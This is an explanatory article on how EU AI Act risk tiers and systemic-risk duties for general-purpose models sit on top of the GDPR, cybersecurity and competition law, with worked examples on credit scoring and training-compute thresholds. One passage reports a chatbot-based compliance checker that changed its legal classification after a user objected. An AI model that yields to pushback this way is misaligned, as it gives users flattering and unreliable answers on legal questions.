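# AI risk tiers and systemic-risk duties, and how they sit on top of data, cybersecurity and competition law

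## Before 2021: what data, cybersecurity and competition law already required

Since 2021, governments have written duties specific to artificial intelligence (AI) on top of older law, often using risk tiers, systemic-risk duties or both. Risk tiers sort uses of AI into legal classes, from banned to unregulated, and the class determines what the people who build or use a system must do. Systemic-risk duties require the companies behind the most capable general-purpose models, which power chatbots and can do many other tasks, to test and document their models and report serious incidents. The European Union (EU) has both in its AI Act of 2024 (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), which it amended in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. China, South Korea and some US states have enacted comparable duties on different legal foundations.

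In February 2020 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published a White Paper, a consultation document on how to regulate AI. According to Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence White Paper*, a legal commentary on it, no EU law dealt with AI specifically at the time, but the rules on data protection, discrimination, consumer protection, product safety and liability covered AI products like any others. An employer who used software to rank job applicants in 2020, for example, had to comply with data protection and discrimination law.

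### The GDPR

Most of that employer's duties came from the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which has applied since 2018. It governs the processing of personal data. Personal data are any information about a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly, so a location record or an online identifier counts as well as a name. Processing covers almost anything done with data, including collecting, consulting and deleting it. The law exempts purely household activity and leaves police work to other rules. It also applies to companies outside the EU that offer goods or services to people in the EU or track their behaviour there.

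The main duties fall on the controller, which is whoever decides why and how to process the data. A processor, such as a cloud host, handles data for the controller under its instructions and has fewer duties. In the hiring example, the employer is the controller because it decided to rank the applicants and how to do it.

A controller needs a legal basis for everything it does with personal data. The GDPR offers six: the person's consent, a contract with that person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, and the "legitimate interests" of the controller or a third party. The last requires a balancing test and is unavailable where the person's own interests or fundamental rights outweigh the interest pursued. *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework* (Graux, Garstka and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, describes legitimate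 interests as the basis that matters most for AI. Asking everyone in a training dataset for consent is often impracticable, and contracts or legal obligations rarely apply. Even where a legal basis exists, the GDPR prohibits processing sensitive data, such as health records or data that reveal ethnic origin, unless one of a closed list of exceptions applies.

A controller with a lawful basis must also follow the principle of data minimisation, which requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose. The controller must specify that purpose when it collects the data. This is difficult in machine learning, where developers often cannot tell in advance which data will be useful. A controller may still use a large dataset if it can explain why its purpose needs that much data.

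The GDPR also gives people rights over data about them, and two of these, access and erasure, matter a good deal for AI. Under the right of access, a rejected applicant can ask the employer whether it holds data about her, get a copy, and learn the purposes, the recipients and (where the data came from someone else) the source. The employer normally has a month to answer and may charge only if the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. Turki (2026), in *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO*, a German news report on planned changes to the GDPR, notes that Uber drivers used access requests to defend their rights as workers, which has little to do with privacy in the everyday sense. The right to erasure lets a person have data deleted when, for instance, the controller no longer needs them, or she withdraws her consent and there is no other legal basis for the processing. Exceptions include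 freedom of expression and legal duties to keep the data.

Article 22 comes closest to a rule about AI. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a lawyer's guide, treats this right as a prohibition in principle, so the employer would have to refrain from such decisions even if no applicant objected. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. A controller that relies on contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

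Article 22's weak point is that it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. It does not apply if a recruiter weighs the software's ranking against other evidence before choosing. It arguably still applies if the recruiter approves whichever candidate ranks first, but the article contains no test for distinguishing the two cases.

The controller must also carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before any processing that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. The GDPR names three cases in particular: systematic and extensive profiling that leads to significant decisions about people, large-scale use of sensitive or criminal-record data, and large-scale monitoring of public areas. The assessment must describe the processing, justify it as necessary and proportionate, set out the risks, and say what the controller will do about them. If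 the risk would be high without those measures, the controller must consult the data protection authority before starting. The authority then has up to eight weeks, or fourteen in complex cases, to give advice if it thinks the plan would break the law. Of the older duties, this one most resembles the assessments that AI laws now require. But the controller writes it, and it covers the processing of data, so it considers how well hiring software picks staff only where that affects applicants' rights.

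These rules still stand as the EU adopted them in 2016, but they may soon change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. According to *A Digital Omnibus* (Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė, 2026), another study for the Parliament, the package would make the definition of personal data depend on whether the organisation holding the data can identify the person. It would also let controllers refuse or charge for access requests made for purposes other than data protection. Critics of the second change call access a "gateway right" because people use it to hold organisations to account in other fields, as the Uber drivers did. The member states settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, when the Council of the EU announced it in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White (2026) reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital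 Omnibus* that they want to keep the present definition of personal data. Negotiations with the Parliament come next.

### Cybersecurity and competition law

The GDPR requires controllers to keep personal data secure. Cybersecurity law protects networks and information systems themselves, whatever data they hold, because hospitals, banks and power grids depend on them. The EU's first general cybersecurity law, the NIS Directive of 2016, required operators of essential services to manage security risks and report serious incidents. Its successor, NIS2, of December 2022, covers mostly larger organisations in 18 sectors, 11 of which it classes as highly critical. The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) of 2024 adds security requirements for digital products. These cybersecurity laws aim to keep systems running and intruders out, so a hiring tool can meet a very high standard of cybersecurity and still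 mark down every applicant over fifty.

Competition law protects rivalry between companies, on the theory that customers then get better products at lower prices. The EU treaties forbid agreements between companies that restrict competition (Article 101) and the abuse of a dominant position (Article 102), and separate rules let the Commission block harmful mergers. Apart from merger control, authorities mostly step in after the conduct has begun. Cullen International's *More than 60 cases and counting* (2026) tracks such cases involving large technology companies in Europe. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) of 2022 instead sets out in advance what the largest platforms, its "gatekeepers", may not do. LexBlog reported in December 2025 that the regulators' group advising on the DMA thinks the Act could apply when gatekeepers build AI into their services. Competition law does not regulate product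 safety, so a dangerous model from a small company in a crowded market raises no issue under it.

The EU was still writing several of these laws while it drafted the AI Act. The Commission proposed NIS2, the DMA and the Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs how platforms handle content and the risks it creates, in December 2020, four months before it proposed the AI Act. All three became law in 2022, while the AI Act was still under negotiation. The Commission proposed the CRA that year, and lawmakers adopted it in October 2024, a few months after the AI Act. So the drafters could not simply fit the AI Act to a settled body of law. Graux and colleagues point out, for example, that the AI Act never expressly mentions NIS2, although a hospital or bank that uses AI may well have to obey both.

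### Rights law and product-safety law

The EU modelled the AI Act on its product-safety law, which sets conditions for putting products on the market. The common scheme, the New Legislative Framework, dates from 2008 and underlies separate laws on toys, lifts, medical devices and many other goods. Before selling a product, the manufacturer must show that it meets the requirements for its category. For some products, an outside body must check this. The manufacturer then signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark, which makes it responsible for the product's compliance. National market surveillance authorities can inspect products, demand the paperwork and keep unsafe goods off the market.

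The GDPR has a different design. It gives a person rights against a controller, for as long as the controller processes her data.

| | GDPR | Product-safety law |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes the main duties | The controller | The manufacturer |
| When the duties begin | When a controller plans to process personal data | Before the product reaches the market |
| How to judge the risk | By the likely effect of this processing on these people | Largely by the category of product |
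| What an affected person can do | Demand access, erasure or human review, and complain to an authority | Little under these rules; enforcement lies with the authorities |

The GDPR and product-safety law have complementary strengths. The GDPR adapts to circumstances, but it relies on controllers to understand the systems they use and on individuals to pursue their claims. Product-safety law regulates the designer, who can change the product before anyone is hurt. It works best where engineers can agree on a measurement, such as the amount of lead in a toy. Testing whether a hiring tool treats women fairly is harder because the answer depends partly on the definition of fairness. Graux and colleagues make a similar criticism of the AI Act, which in their view stretches product-safety logic into areas such as human rights, where the usual conformity checks may not work well. *EU Digital Laws*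 (2026), a comparison by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, also classes the AI Act as product-safety regulation that incorporates a concern for individual rights.

### What the older laws left uncovered

Some AI can kill people without processing personal data. The European Commission's web page *AI Act* gives safety components in transport as an example. A program that sets the points on a railway may read only track sensors, in which case the GDPR would not apply if it failed. Product-safety and railway rules would cover part of this risk, but the 2020 White Paper found gaps in general safety law. *High-risk AI*, a summary by the law firm CMS, reports that this law did not cover services and that, outside a few sectors with explicit rules, it was unclear whether software sold on its own counted as a product. Hunton's *European Commission publishes plans for regulation of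 AI* adds the problem of products that learn to do something different after they go on sale.

The hiring tool shows a different gap. Suppose the vendor sells the software outright and the employer runs it on its own computers. The vendor may be a controller for any personal data it used to train the tool, but it does not decide why or how the employer processes applicants' data. It is therefore neither controller nor processor for the ranking, and the employer is responsible for a design it did not choose. If the vendor then issues an update that changes the scoring, the employer may have to revise its DPIA to cover a change that, as Graux and colleagues note of a similar case, it may be unable to see or understand.

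A model can also be dangerous before anyone has used it. One that is very good at finding exploitable flaws in software, for example, could be stolen from its developer's servers before release. The GDPR covers the personal data in such a model's training set, but not its ability to hack. Product-safety duties apply to goods that reach the market and depend mainly on their intended purpose, which a general-purpose model does not really have. Cybersecurity law might require a developer in a covered sector to secure its servers, but would not require anyone to assess what a thief could do with the model.

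Other harms have no particular victim. If someone used a text generator to fill local news sites with invented stories before an election, the stories would harm the election, but no single voter could show that anyone had misused her data unless the operator had profiled readers to target them. The GDPR would then apply to the profiling. Since August 2023 the DSA has required the largest platforms to assess such risks on their own services, but it places no such duty on a model developer that does not run one of those platforms.

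It is debatable how strongly these gaps supported the case for a separate AI law. Much of the early evidence for them came from the Commission, which later proposed that law, and the Commission accepted in its White Paper that amending existing legislation might solve some of the problems. Better product rules could probably have fixed the railway example. The other three examples make a stronger case, because the older laws either did not place duties on the right party or applied too late. Graux and colleagues also argue more generally that AI systems act in ways nobody can fully foresee and that the risk depends on the combined choices of developers, manufacturers and users, whereas older laws tend to assume that a harm can be traced to one responsible party.

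### Overlap, gap and conflict

Adding a new law to old ones can go wrong in more than one way, and three words help to keep the cases apart.

Two laws overlap when they require the same or nearly the same thing of the same organisation. A public body that adopts a hiring tool may owe a DPIA under the GDPR and a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) under the AI Act. The two assessments partly cover the same issues, although they follow different procedures and fall under different authorities. Doing both costs money, but Graux and colleagues warn that harmonising such duties could weaken the separate protections each law exists to give.

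A gap is a harm or an actor that no law reaches, like the software vendor above. (Graux and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for places where neither the GDPR nor the AI Act makes clear how to reconcile their duties.)

Two laws can conflict, in the sense that obeying one makes it harder to obey the other, even when it is possible to obey both. The AI Act requires automatic logs of what certain systems do, and IAPP observes that those logs may capture personal data and so complicate requests for erasure. The GDPR lifts the duty to erase data that another EU law obliges the controller to keep, so an employer can keep the logs the AI Act requires without breaking either law. The employer still has to work out which entries the AI Act obliges it to keep, because the exception covers only those and the AI Act leaves the GDPR fully in force.

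## 2021 to 2024: the EU sorts AI systems by risk

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and built it on the product-safety model. A company that develops an AI system and sells it, or puts it into use under its own name, is the system's provider. If the system is high-risk, the provider must first show that the system meets a set of requirements. In the hiring example, the vendor is the provider, so it will be responsible for the design of its tool whether or not it is a controller under the GDPR. The employer is a deployer, a professional user of the system, and has fewer duties. The high-risk rules do not apply yet, because lawmakers have postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

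The proposal also copied the way product law handles technical detail. The Act sets general requirements, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and European standards bodies turn them into technical standards (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026, *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*). The law presumes that a provider who follows those standards complies. Much also depends on the system's intended purpose, which the provider defines in its documentation, as a ladder maker states what load a ladder can bear.

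Lawmakers kept this scheme when they adopted the Act in June 2024, but with several changes. They increased the number of banned practices from four to eight. The proposal had treated every system with a listed use as high-risk, but lawmakers let some providers avoid that classification by showing that their system poses no significant risk. They also added rules for general-purpose models and required some deployers to assess the impact on fundamental rights. Finally, they gave affected people the right to complain to an authority and to have certain decisions explained, which product-safety law does not normally offer.

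The European Commission describes the AI Act as having four risk tiers: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or no risk. The Act bans practices in the top tier and sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems. It requires disclosure for limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, and places almost no requirements on the rest, such as spam filters.

### Classifying a bank's credit-scoring system

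A provider finds its AI system's tier by answering a series of questions, and the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* offers a checklist for deciding whether a system is high-risk. Suppose a bank trains a model on its past loans to estimate how likely each applicant is to repay, and loan officers see the score before making a decision. The bank built the model for its own use, so it is both provider and deployer.

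Under Article 3, an AI system is a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The bank's trained model qualifies. A scorecard would not qualify if staff wrote every rule by hand ("subtract 20 points for a missed payment"), because it infers nothing. Simple statistical methods are harder to classify. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 exclude some systems because of their "limited capacity" to analyse patterns, but *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026) points out that the guidelines never define this phrase.

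**Does Article 5 ban the use?** Since February 2025 Article 5 has banned, with some exceptions:

- harmful manipulation or deception
- harmful exploitation of vulnerabilities such as age or disability
- social scoring
- predicting from profiling alone that someone will commit a crime
- building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping
- emotion recognition at work or in education
- using biometric data to deduce traits such as religion
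- real-time remote biometric identification (face recognition, for example) for law enforcement in public places

From 2 December 2026, the EU also bans AI that generates sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment of July 2026, added this ban. That amendment is separate from the Digital Omnibus on data law, which is still under negotiation. The ban can apply to an ordinary image generator whose provider never intended such use, if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the material and the provider has not taken reasonable steps to prevent it.

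The ban most relevant to the bank is the one on social scoring. The Act forbids rating people over time by their social behaviour or personal traits if the rating leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate. The bank should be able to use someone's repayment history to decide on a loan, but marking applicants down for what they post about politics might break the ban. The 2021 proposal applied the ban only to public authorities and those acting for them, so it would not have covered a private bank.

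Article 6(1) makes an AI system high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU product laws in Annex I, and if that law requires an outside body to assess the product. The Annex I laws cover toys, lifts and medical devices, among other things. For certain products, including cars, aircraft and (since the July 2026 amendment) machinery, the Act's requirements apply to manufacturers through the sector's own rules instead of directly.

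The same amendment narrowed the term "safety component". AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or similar purposes no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Software that shortens the wait for a lift would normally not count, but it would if a fault could open the doors between floors. None of this affects the bank, because a credit score is not a product under any Annex I law.

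Annex III lists uses of AI in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The uses listed under essential services include evaluating the creditworthiness of natural persons or establishing their credit score, except in systems that detect financial fraud. The bank's system is on the list because it scores natural persons, and would not be if it scored only companies.

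**Does the Article 6(3) exemption apply?** A listed system escapes the high-risk tier if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, this applies where the system is meant to do one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
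- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment that falls under Annex III

Software that sorts incoming loan documents into folders could qualify. The bank might also invoke the last condition for its score, arguing that the score only prepares a decision that its loan officers make.

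The argument fails because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. The AI Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as predicting her economic situation, reliability or behaviour. Credit scoring fits that definition. A loan officer who really weighs the evidence therefore takes the decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but does not change the system's tier under the AI Act.

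A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning beforehand and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can ask to see the reasoning, but nobody has to approve it in advance. The July 2026 amendment kept the registration requirement but shortened the form.

Article 50 requires providers to tell people when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless that is obvious, and to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that machines can detect. Deployers must disclose deepfakes, certain AI-generated text on matters of public interest, and the use of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation. These duties apply in addition to any high-risk duties, so a system can fall into more than one tier. A score that only loan officers see triggers no duties under Article 50, but if a chatbot took the application, its provider would have to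 ensure that applicants were told it was an AI system. Article 26 separately requires the bank, as deployer, to tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to help decide on their loans.

The credit-scoring system is therefore high-risk, but the Commission's checklist also covers timing. If the bank puts the system into use before the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027, they will apply to it only if the bank later changes the system's design significantly.

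### What a high-risk provider must do

Articles 9 to 15 contain the core requirements.

| Article | What the provider must do | In the bank's case |
|---|---|---|
| 9: risk management | Identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, test the system, and repeat this throughout its life | Consider wrongful refusals as well as loans that people cannot repay |
| 10: data | Use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and check them for bias | Allow for the fact that the bank knows who repaid only among people it lent to |
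| 11: documentation | Describe the design, data and test results before the system goes into use, and keep the file current | Keep a file from which a supervisor could judge whether the model complies |
| 12: logs | Build the system to record events automatically | Make it possible to trace a faulty score |
| 13: instructions | Tell deployers what the system is for, how accurate it is and where it may fail | State whether it is less accurate for some groups, such as recent immigrants |
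| 14: human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it | Let loan officers disregard a score, and warn them against trusting it too readily |
| 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an appropriate level of each and hold it over the system's life | Check that the model still works in a recession, and protect its training data from tampering |

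The provider also needs a quality management system, a set of written procedures for meeting these requirements. Banks must already follow financial rules on internal governance, and the Act accepts compliance with those rules in place of most of this duty. Banks must still meet the requirements in Articles 9 to 15.

Before the system goes into use, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the requirements. For most Annex III uses, including credit scoring, the provider does this itself. It verifies that its quality management system complies, checks the technical documentation against the requirements, and confirms that its design process and monitoring plan match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark and registers the system. If it later modifies the system substantially, it must repeat the assessment.

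Among Annex III uses, only biometrics can involve an outside assessor, which EU law calls a notified body. A provider of a biometric system must use one unless it has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards, in which case it may do the assessment itself. AI in an Annex I product goes through the assessment required by the law covering that product, with the AI requirements added. Some of those laws let manufacturers do their own assessments if they follow harmonised standards. The July 2026 amendment confirms that manufacturers keep this option when they add high-risk AI, provided they also apply standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

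So the bank decides which tier its system is in, tests the system, and certifies the result. Self-assessment is normal for many ordinary products, and it saves small companies from waiting for an outside assessor. But it works best when companies have agreed standards to test against, and the AI standards are late. Frohnapfel and colleagues report that the standards bodies had planned to publish them in 2025. The delay was one of lawmakers' main reasons for postponing the high-risk rules.

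### How reliably people can classify

Credit scoring is easy to classify because Annex III names it. To find out how common harder cases are, the German industry initiative appliedAI classified 106 business systems in *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), while the Act was still being negotiated. The systems came from a public library of examples in ten business functions, from marketing to law.

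| Result | Systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 19 | 18% |
| Low-risk | 44 | 42% |
| Unclear | 42 | 40% |
| Possibly prohibited | 1 | 1% |

The high-risk share could therefore have been from 18% to 58%, compared with the Commission's estimate of 5% to 15%. Nine of the ten human resources systems were high-risk, while seven of the ten in accounting and finance were unclear. Most of the doubt came from undefined terms. For instance, it was hard to say whether an app that predicts when a lift needs maintenance is a safety component, since the app is not part of the lift.

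These shares are out of date because lawmakers later defined some of the terms and added the Article 6(3) exemption. One of the 19 high-risk systems recognised a bank's callers by their voices, and the adopted Act excludes systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity. appliedAI also acknowledged that its descriptions of the systems were sometimes too thin to determine their risk class, and that its sample did not represent AI as a whole. Its discussions with EU institutions suggested that most of the unclear cases would probably be low-risk.

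Classifying AI systems remains difficult under the adopted text. Schnitzer and colleagues turned the text into an online questionnaire and gave it to 78 employees of a large industrial company, 11 under observation and 67 on their own. Of the 67, 21 had trouble with particular questions, and nine of them named the question about Annex I, which requires some knowledge of about 20 product laws. Some of the observed participants misread the Article 5 questions, thinking about how someone might misuse their system rather than what it was for. The study recorded difficulty and confidence but did not measure how often people reached the right tier, and it predates the new definition of a safety component.

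Many companies will turn to free online checkers instead. In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) examined 12 of them, one of which had about 344,000 visits in May 2026. Ten covered the bans and the high-risk rules in Articles 5 and 6 of the Act, but only four or five covered each of Articles 9 to 15. A user may therefore learn that her system is high-risk but little about what to do next. The team also wrote six test scenarios, including a CV-screening tool, a shop's chatbot and a spam filter, and ran them through the eight checkers that use questionnaires. In the 48 resulting reports, an average of 65% of sentences contained a hedge such as "may" or "likely". Some of this hedging is justified, since the answer often depends on facts the tool does not have.

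Some of the tools gave wrong answers. One questionnaire classed any real-time biometric identification as prohibited, although the ban covers only law enforcement in public places. A chatbot-based checker wrongly called a system prohibited when the checker ran on the language model GPT-4o, but correctly called it high-risk when running on GPT-5. In another conversation, the checker changed its answer from prohibited to high-risk after the user objected. Newer models may well do better, but Tao and colleagues also found that none of the 12 tools checked whether the user's description was complete or consistent. A provider that wants a lower tier can therefore leave out an inconvenient fact and try again.

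Tao and colleagues give no overall error rate, because they did not establish a legally correct answer for every case. Nobody has yet shown how often people classify systems correctly under the adopted Act, and it is hard to see how anyone could without court rulings. The three studies do suggest that most of the difficulty is with borderline cases. The Act required the European Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) came out in May, and DIHK, the association of German chambers of commerce, responded by asking for clearer definitions of terms including "safety component" and "material influence".

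### Do lists and product tests suit the risks?

The list of high-risk uses in Annex III is a rough guide to danger. It covers AI that prices life and health insurance but not car insurance, although an insurer may profile customers in much the same way for both. Yet a credit union that uses a small trained model to approve €200 loans has a high-risk system, because the model profiles people and the Act sets no minimum loan. General-purpose models fit such a list poorly because they have no single intended use.

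A deeper objection is about fundamental rights, for which Graux and colleagues doubt that conformity checks work well. Credit scoring shows why. Two models may each judge 900 of 1,000 applicants correctly but be wrong about different people, and so disagree about as many as 200 applicants. Someone whom one model rejects might have got her loan if the bank had happened to train the other. Frohnapfel and colleagues call this predictive multiplicity and argue that it makes such decisions arbitrary for the person concerned, even if the models are accurate on average.

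They also think the Act can deal with it. Article 13 requires instructions to report, where appropriate, how a system performs for "specific persons or groups of persons", which they read as covering individuals as well as averages. They propose that providers train several comparably accurate models, measure how often the models disagree about the same person, and pass the results to deployers so that a human can review the contested cases more closely. This seems practical, and suggests that product testing can do more to protect individual rights than its critics assume. But it only identifies the applicants the models disagree about. It doesn't settle whether a fair system should approve equal shares of men and women or make equally few mistakes about each, and a technical standards committee seems poorly suited to decide that.

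Defenders of fixed lists usually reply that they give legal certainty. Under the GDPR, each controller must judge whether its processing is risky enough to need a DPIA, whereas a company planning a credit-scoring product can read Annex III and learn whether the product counts as high-risk before spending any money. This matters commercially, since vendors told appliedAI that customers were already reluctant to use AI that might turn out to be high-risk.

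The reply is convincing for uses that the list names plainly, but much less convincing for the lift app. The Article 6(3) exemption makes classification somewhat less certain to spare harmless systems, and the profiling rule restores that certainty for systems that judge individuals. This is a reasonable compromise, and the boundaries may become clearer with practice. Schnitzer and colleagues note that the EU's risk classes for medical devices, which are fairly well settled, rest on decades of experience. The Commission can also add uses to Annex III without a new law, but only within the eight existing areas.

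## 2022 to 2025: a separate class for models with systemic risk

The Commission's 2021 proposal classified AI systems by their intended use, which was clear for most AI products at the time. ChatGPT, which the US company OpenAI released in November 2022, was not built for one particular use. It could write a wedding speech, explain a contract, rank job applicants or find a bug in a program. Under the proposal, it would probably have stayed outside the high-risk tier until a company offered it for a listed use such as hiring. Most of the duties would then have fallen on that company, which might have been a small one that paid for access to the model and could not examine how OpenAI had trained it.

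Lawmakers took about a year to agree on a response. In December 2022 the member states' governments added a provision on "general purpose AI" to their version of the Act, but left the details for the Commission to settle later. The Parliament's version of June 2023 put duties directly on the developers of "foundation models", its name for the large models underneath products like ChatGPT. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for models because they feared such rules would hold back European developers. They proposed codes of conduct instead.

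The negotiators agreed on two levels of duty in December 2023. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, with some relief for open-source models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, and the open-source relief does not apply to them. The definition of "systemic risk", a term taken from a quite different field, therefore determines which providers have the extra duties.

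### From bank failures to online platforms

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) traces the idea of systemic risk to finance. In the bank runs of the 1930s, the failure of a few local banks could set off failures across the financial system. Central bankers brought the term into policy in 1990 with the Lamfalussy Report, which dealt with payments between banks. After the 2008 crisis, the EU defined it in law as a risk of disruption to the financial system that could seriously harm the internal market and the real economy. In all these cases the danger came from the connections between institutions, so a regulator who examined each bank separately might find them all healthy and still miss it.

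The DSA carried the term over to online services in 2022. Article 33 picks out the largest platforms and search engines. The European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026) gives the line as 45 million monthly users in the EU, or 10% of its population. Article 34 then requires these services to assess the systemic risks that arise from their design, functioning and use. The DSA never defines such a risk, but it lists four kinds:

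- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights
- harm to public debate, elections and public security
- harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors, or people's physical and mental well-being

Some scholars complain that an open list like this leaves regulators and platforms to negotiate what the term means. Still, there is a clear reason to single out large services, since a large platform's recommendation software can show millions of people a false rumour that would reach few on a small forum.

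The AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" for a third purpose, and this time lawmakers defined it. The definition is based mainly on what a model can do, whereas the DSA's approach is based on how many users a service has and financial regulation's on how institutions depend on one another.

### How a model enters the class

To fall into this class, a model must first be general-purpose. Under Article 3(63), it must show "significant generality", competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and be capable of being built into many other products. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) say a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and if it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. There are exceptions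 in both directions. For example, a model that only transcribes speech does not qualify even if its training took 10²⁴ FLOP. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

Article 3(65) then defines systemic risk by three conditions. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the products that other companies build on it. For example, if a model could walk a novice through breaking into a hospital's network, hundreds of products that run on it might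 be able to do the same.

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Because this standard is relative, the Commission expects the required level to rise over time.

Because "most advanced" is hard to measure, Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The European Commission can change this threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and must do so when necessary to keep up with the technology. It has said that it might change the threshold or add others. The July 2026 amendment did not change the threshold, which is still 10²⁵ in the Commission's *Article 51*, a web page with the law as it stood on 27 July 2026.

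The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It must judge whether the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, using the criteria in Annex XIII (text reproduced by Prighter). These include the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, autonomy, access to tools and the number of users. A model is presumed to have a high market impact if its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

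Providers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that they will cross it. Under the guidelines, they should estimate the total training compute before the main training run starts, since they have to reserve the computers in advance, and report it to two significant figures. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can still designate the model as having systemic risk and fine the company. *Article 52* also requires the Commission to publish and update a list of the models in the class, while protecting trade secrets.

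A provider can argue in its notification that its model does not belong in the systemic-risk class. The provider carries the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission agrees, the duties end when it tells the provider. If the Commission designated the model under Annex XIII, the provider must wait six months before asking for a reassessment and must give new reasons.

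Under the Commission's guidelines, safeguards count towards a provider's duty to reduce risk but do not remove the model from the class. Hacker and colleagues suggest instead that a model with near-perfect guardrails might have high-impact capabilities and yet present no systemic risk, in which case it should stay out of the class. The Commission's position is stronger, because a provider whose guardrails took its model out of the class would no longer have to show that those guardrails work.

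### Estimating training compute

A common rule of thumb gives a rough total for a language model:

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

A token is a word or part of a word. To predict each token in its training data, the model performs about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six.

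The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is almost four times the threshold. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens falls on the other side:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The smaller model would have needed about 24 trillion tokens to reach the line.

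The rule covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. According to *Recital 111*, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, the legal total includes everything the provider does before release to make the model more capable, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. It therefore also includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the provider's software strengthens whatever led to good answers. If the provider of the 70-billion-parameter model used reinforcement learning, each token of an attempt would take roughly two operations per parameter to generate and another six to learn from. The model would cross the threshold after about 6.6 trillion such tokens, though the pre-training estimate would still put it well below. The guidelines therefore tell providers to keep counting after the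 first estimate.

Inference, the computation a model performs while answering users, does not count at all. That is a more serious omission, because many current models get better results by reasoning for longer before they answer. Two models trained with the same amount of computation can achieve very different results if one has a minute for each problem and the other has a day. Better training methods also let developers reach a given level of capability with fewer operations. Over time, a fixed threshold therefore misses efficient new models while still covering older ones that are no longer considered advanced.

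### When another company modifies the model

If the original provider of a model trains it further, the guidelines treat the result as the same model, whose lifecycle began with the main pre-training run. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, explains that a smaller version of a general-purpose model also counts as general-purpose.

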